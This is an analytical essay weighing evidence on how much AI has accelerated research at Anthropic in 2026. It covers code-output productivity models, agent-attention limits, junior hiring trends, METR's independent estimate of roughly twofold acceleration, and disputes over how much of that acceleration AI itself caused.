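Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July note, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the gain would be if the new code were as good as the old. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

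Kwa's simplest model divides research into code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, the value of their work is the square root of the product of the two, as in METR's example of an engineer's documents and code changes. Producing eight times as much code with no other change then multiplies that value by √8, or about 2.83.

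This assumes a particular answer to the question of how far code can replace other work. A researcher who can run ten quick experiments may not need to think as hard about which one to run, and in that case code is a good substitute for thought. If each experiment needs a day of careful interpretation, extra code is nearly useless without extra thought. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input replaces another easily and zero when people can only use them in fixed proportions. The square-root rule corresponds to σ = 1. For other values, let c be how many times faster people code per hour, U the total gain and M the rise in code output. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

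U = (½ × c^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = c^σ × U^(1−σ).

Setting M to 8 gives the following results.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The total gain hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the eightfold rise in code limits the possible combinations of coding speed and coding time. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their coding time to other work, so they must have coded 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved nearly all their time into coding, so much of the extra code comes from the added hours and less from speed.

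All three totals exceed 2, the limit that the bottleneck formula sets when AI helps with only half of the work. The formula holds the proportions of tasks fixed, so code output could at most double too, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Either the proportions changed, as Kwa's model allows, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

The second possibility is the main objection. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks under both conditions wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long, Kwa's rough central estimate, its real output rose by a factor of 4.4 and the total gain is about 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. Real output would then have risen by a factor of about 2.7, and the total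 gain would be 1.6. Much of the code may also go into products such as Claude Code, which earn money but do little to improve the next model.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain the whole trend. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and it more than tripled in the next six months without the models becoming much wordier. This is good evidence that the code isn't just getting longer, but weaker evidence that the extra code is valuable. In the model, researchers divide their time to get the most research done. But an agent can produce a dashboard or a large set of tests for a few minutes of human attention, and people may accept the result because it is there or because coding this way is fun. Such "Cadillac tasks" add to M without adding much to research. Kwa considers a total gain below 2 possible but unlikely,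 and estimates about 2.5.

### Human attention and junior hiring

If Anthropic's staff produce so much more code, something other than writing code probably limits what they achieve. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, identify human attention as the limit. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The team also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people cannot alone explain the increase.

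Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights a calculation from the study. At 250 words a minute, a member of the engineering and research staff would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. For legal and policy staff, the figure is 26 hours. Much of what agents write is intermediate work that nobody needs to read. But survey respondents who say that their agents' output would have taken months by hand are estimating the size of a body of work they have mostly not read.

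Pistillo and colleagues quote the study's finding that Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). They also build tools to monitor the agents and use some agents to sort other agents' requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Respondents could easily forget the time they spend managing agents when asked how long a task took.

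Hiring records are a useful check on what staff say because they show what managers do. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's figures, which show that since early 2025 juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Anthropic also tripled in size. If its technical staff grew from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42.

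华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. That same month, Anthropic published the poll in which only one of eighteen respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace a junior researcher. These results can both be right because a team whose senior members use agents for routine work may need two juniors instead of three, even if no agent could do any junior's whole job. The polls' question about full replacement could therefore miss a change that was already affecting who got hired.

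The managers' explanation is still a self-report. Anthropic may attract more experienced applicants than it used to because it is now well known, and a manager who prefers them might give AI as the reason. Hiring managers told the team that they now look more for autonomy and judgement than for technical knowledge, which fits the account that agents are taking over routine work. Outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing because it appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. A company about to sell shares has reason to present itself as an early example of the future of work.

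On the same day, Anthropic released a second report comparing survey answers from 1,334 of its employees with a poll of 10,980 US adults (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). Ten times as many employees responded as in its August 2025 survey, so its staff surveys no longer have to rely on small samples.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Faster tasks and more code don't necessarily lead to better models. To find out whether they had, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied employee surveys and internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay it.

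METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence in detail.

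The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would therefore measure less acceleration.

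Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this is because either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also depends on the starting period, because an unusually slow stretch before October 2025 would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure.

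Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result ran against these expectations, so the investigators are less likely to have read their own opinions into the data.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording gave a different impression. In August it said publicly that AI had sped its research up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling caused by AI as a dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR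 but not on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already crossed that threshold. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

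### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, with other causes adding the other 0.2. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life".

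The calculation of the 1.9 uses only benchmark scores, not the staff surveys. The surveys could have influenced the 80%, because deciding how much AI contributed requires knowing something about how it changed people's work, and surveys and interviews are the obvious sources. METR had good reason to give the surveys little weight. In May it had concluded that an earlier Anthropic poll provided "little evidence" about the overall risk from automated research.

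Outsiders can't check how METR weighed the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, so readers have the judgement of people who saw the data, but the 80% is much harder to test than the benchmark trend.

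Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, since the researchers would otherwise spend their extra time waiting for results. Tadepalli uses the model from Redwood Research's essay, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46, which is less than half the gain. By similar reasoning, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

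METR's finding about training compute does not resolve this objection, because researchers use separate computing power for experiments. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a contribution from AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI contributed indirectly to any progress made with those chips. The distinction matters for policy because a government can limit chips more easily than it can limit how well researchers use their tools.

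In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that progress has roughly doubled through extra labour without a shortage of computing power, which would rule out the strictest views about bottlenecks. That argument is much weaker if computing power for experiments grew at the same time. Davidson still considers a bottleneck plausible later.

### Which survey answers would fit a doubling

The full formula in Redwood Research's essay can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gain in labour that would produce a given pace of progress. The exponent a is the importance of labour relative to computing power. The table uses METR's central figure and the two ends of its plausible range, and counts only the 80% of each acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

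| Overall pace | Pace from AI alone | Labour gain needed if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.55 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 14 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 59 | 9.3 | 5.7 |

The gains in this table range from 1.6 to 59, so almost any survey answer would be consistent with it. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview fits the middle of the table well. A gain of 2, the median answer in the poll about Opus 4.6, fits the top row, which METR also considers plausible. If computing power for experiments grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, a labour gain of 2.5 would be enough to double the pace.

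Anthropic's own model fits less well. The company estimated for Mythos Preview that doubling the pace of progress takes a fortyfold productivity gain. On that estimate, even the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI would require a gain of about 23-fold, far more than the staff polls reported on average. Either METR's estimate is too high, or productivity matters more for progress than Anthropic assumed in the spring, or AI contributes in ways that a question about staff productivity doesn't measure.

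Even if the table were narrower, the match between 4 and 4.2 would not be confirmation. The labour gain in the model is a gain in value, so if Anthropic's staff reported speed instead, the agreement is a coincidence. The staff were also describing one model in the spring, while METR measured progress over the year to October, some of which came from research that people did with weaker models.

The two numbers are also not fully independent. METR's investigators had seen staff surveys and interviewed some of the same workforce before they settled on the 80% used in the table. If employees overrate their tools, this could have raised both the survey answer and the share of progress credited to AI.

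Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose staff are twice as productive as before but report being four times as productive. Suppose also that agents working mostly on their own produce as much as the staff now do, and that no employee counts this work when answering. Total labour would then have risen fourfold. The survey would give the right figure for total labour but overstate the staff's own productivity by a factor of two. Its estimate of total labour would become wrong if either error changed.
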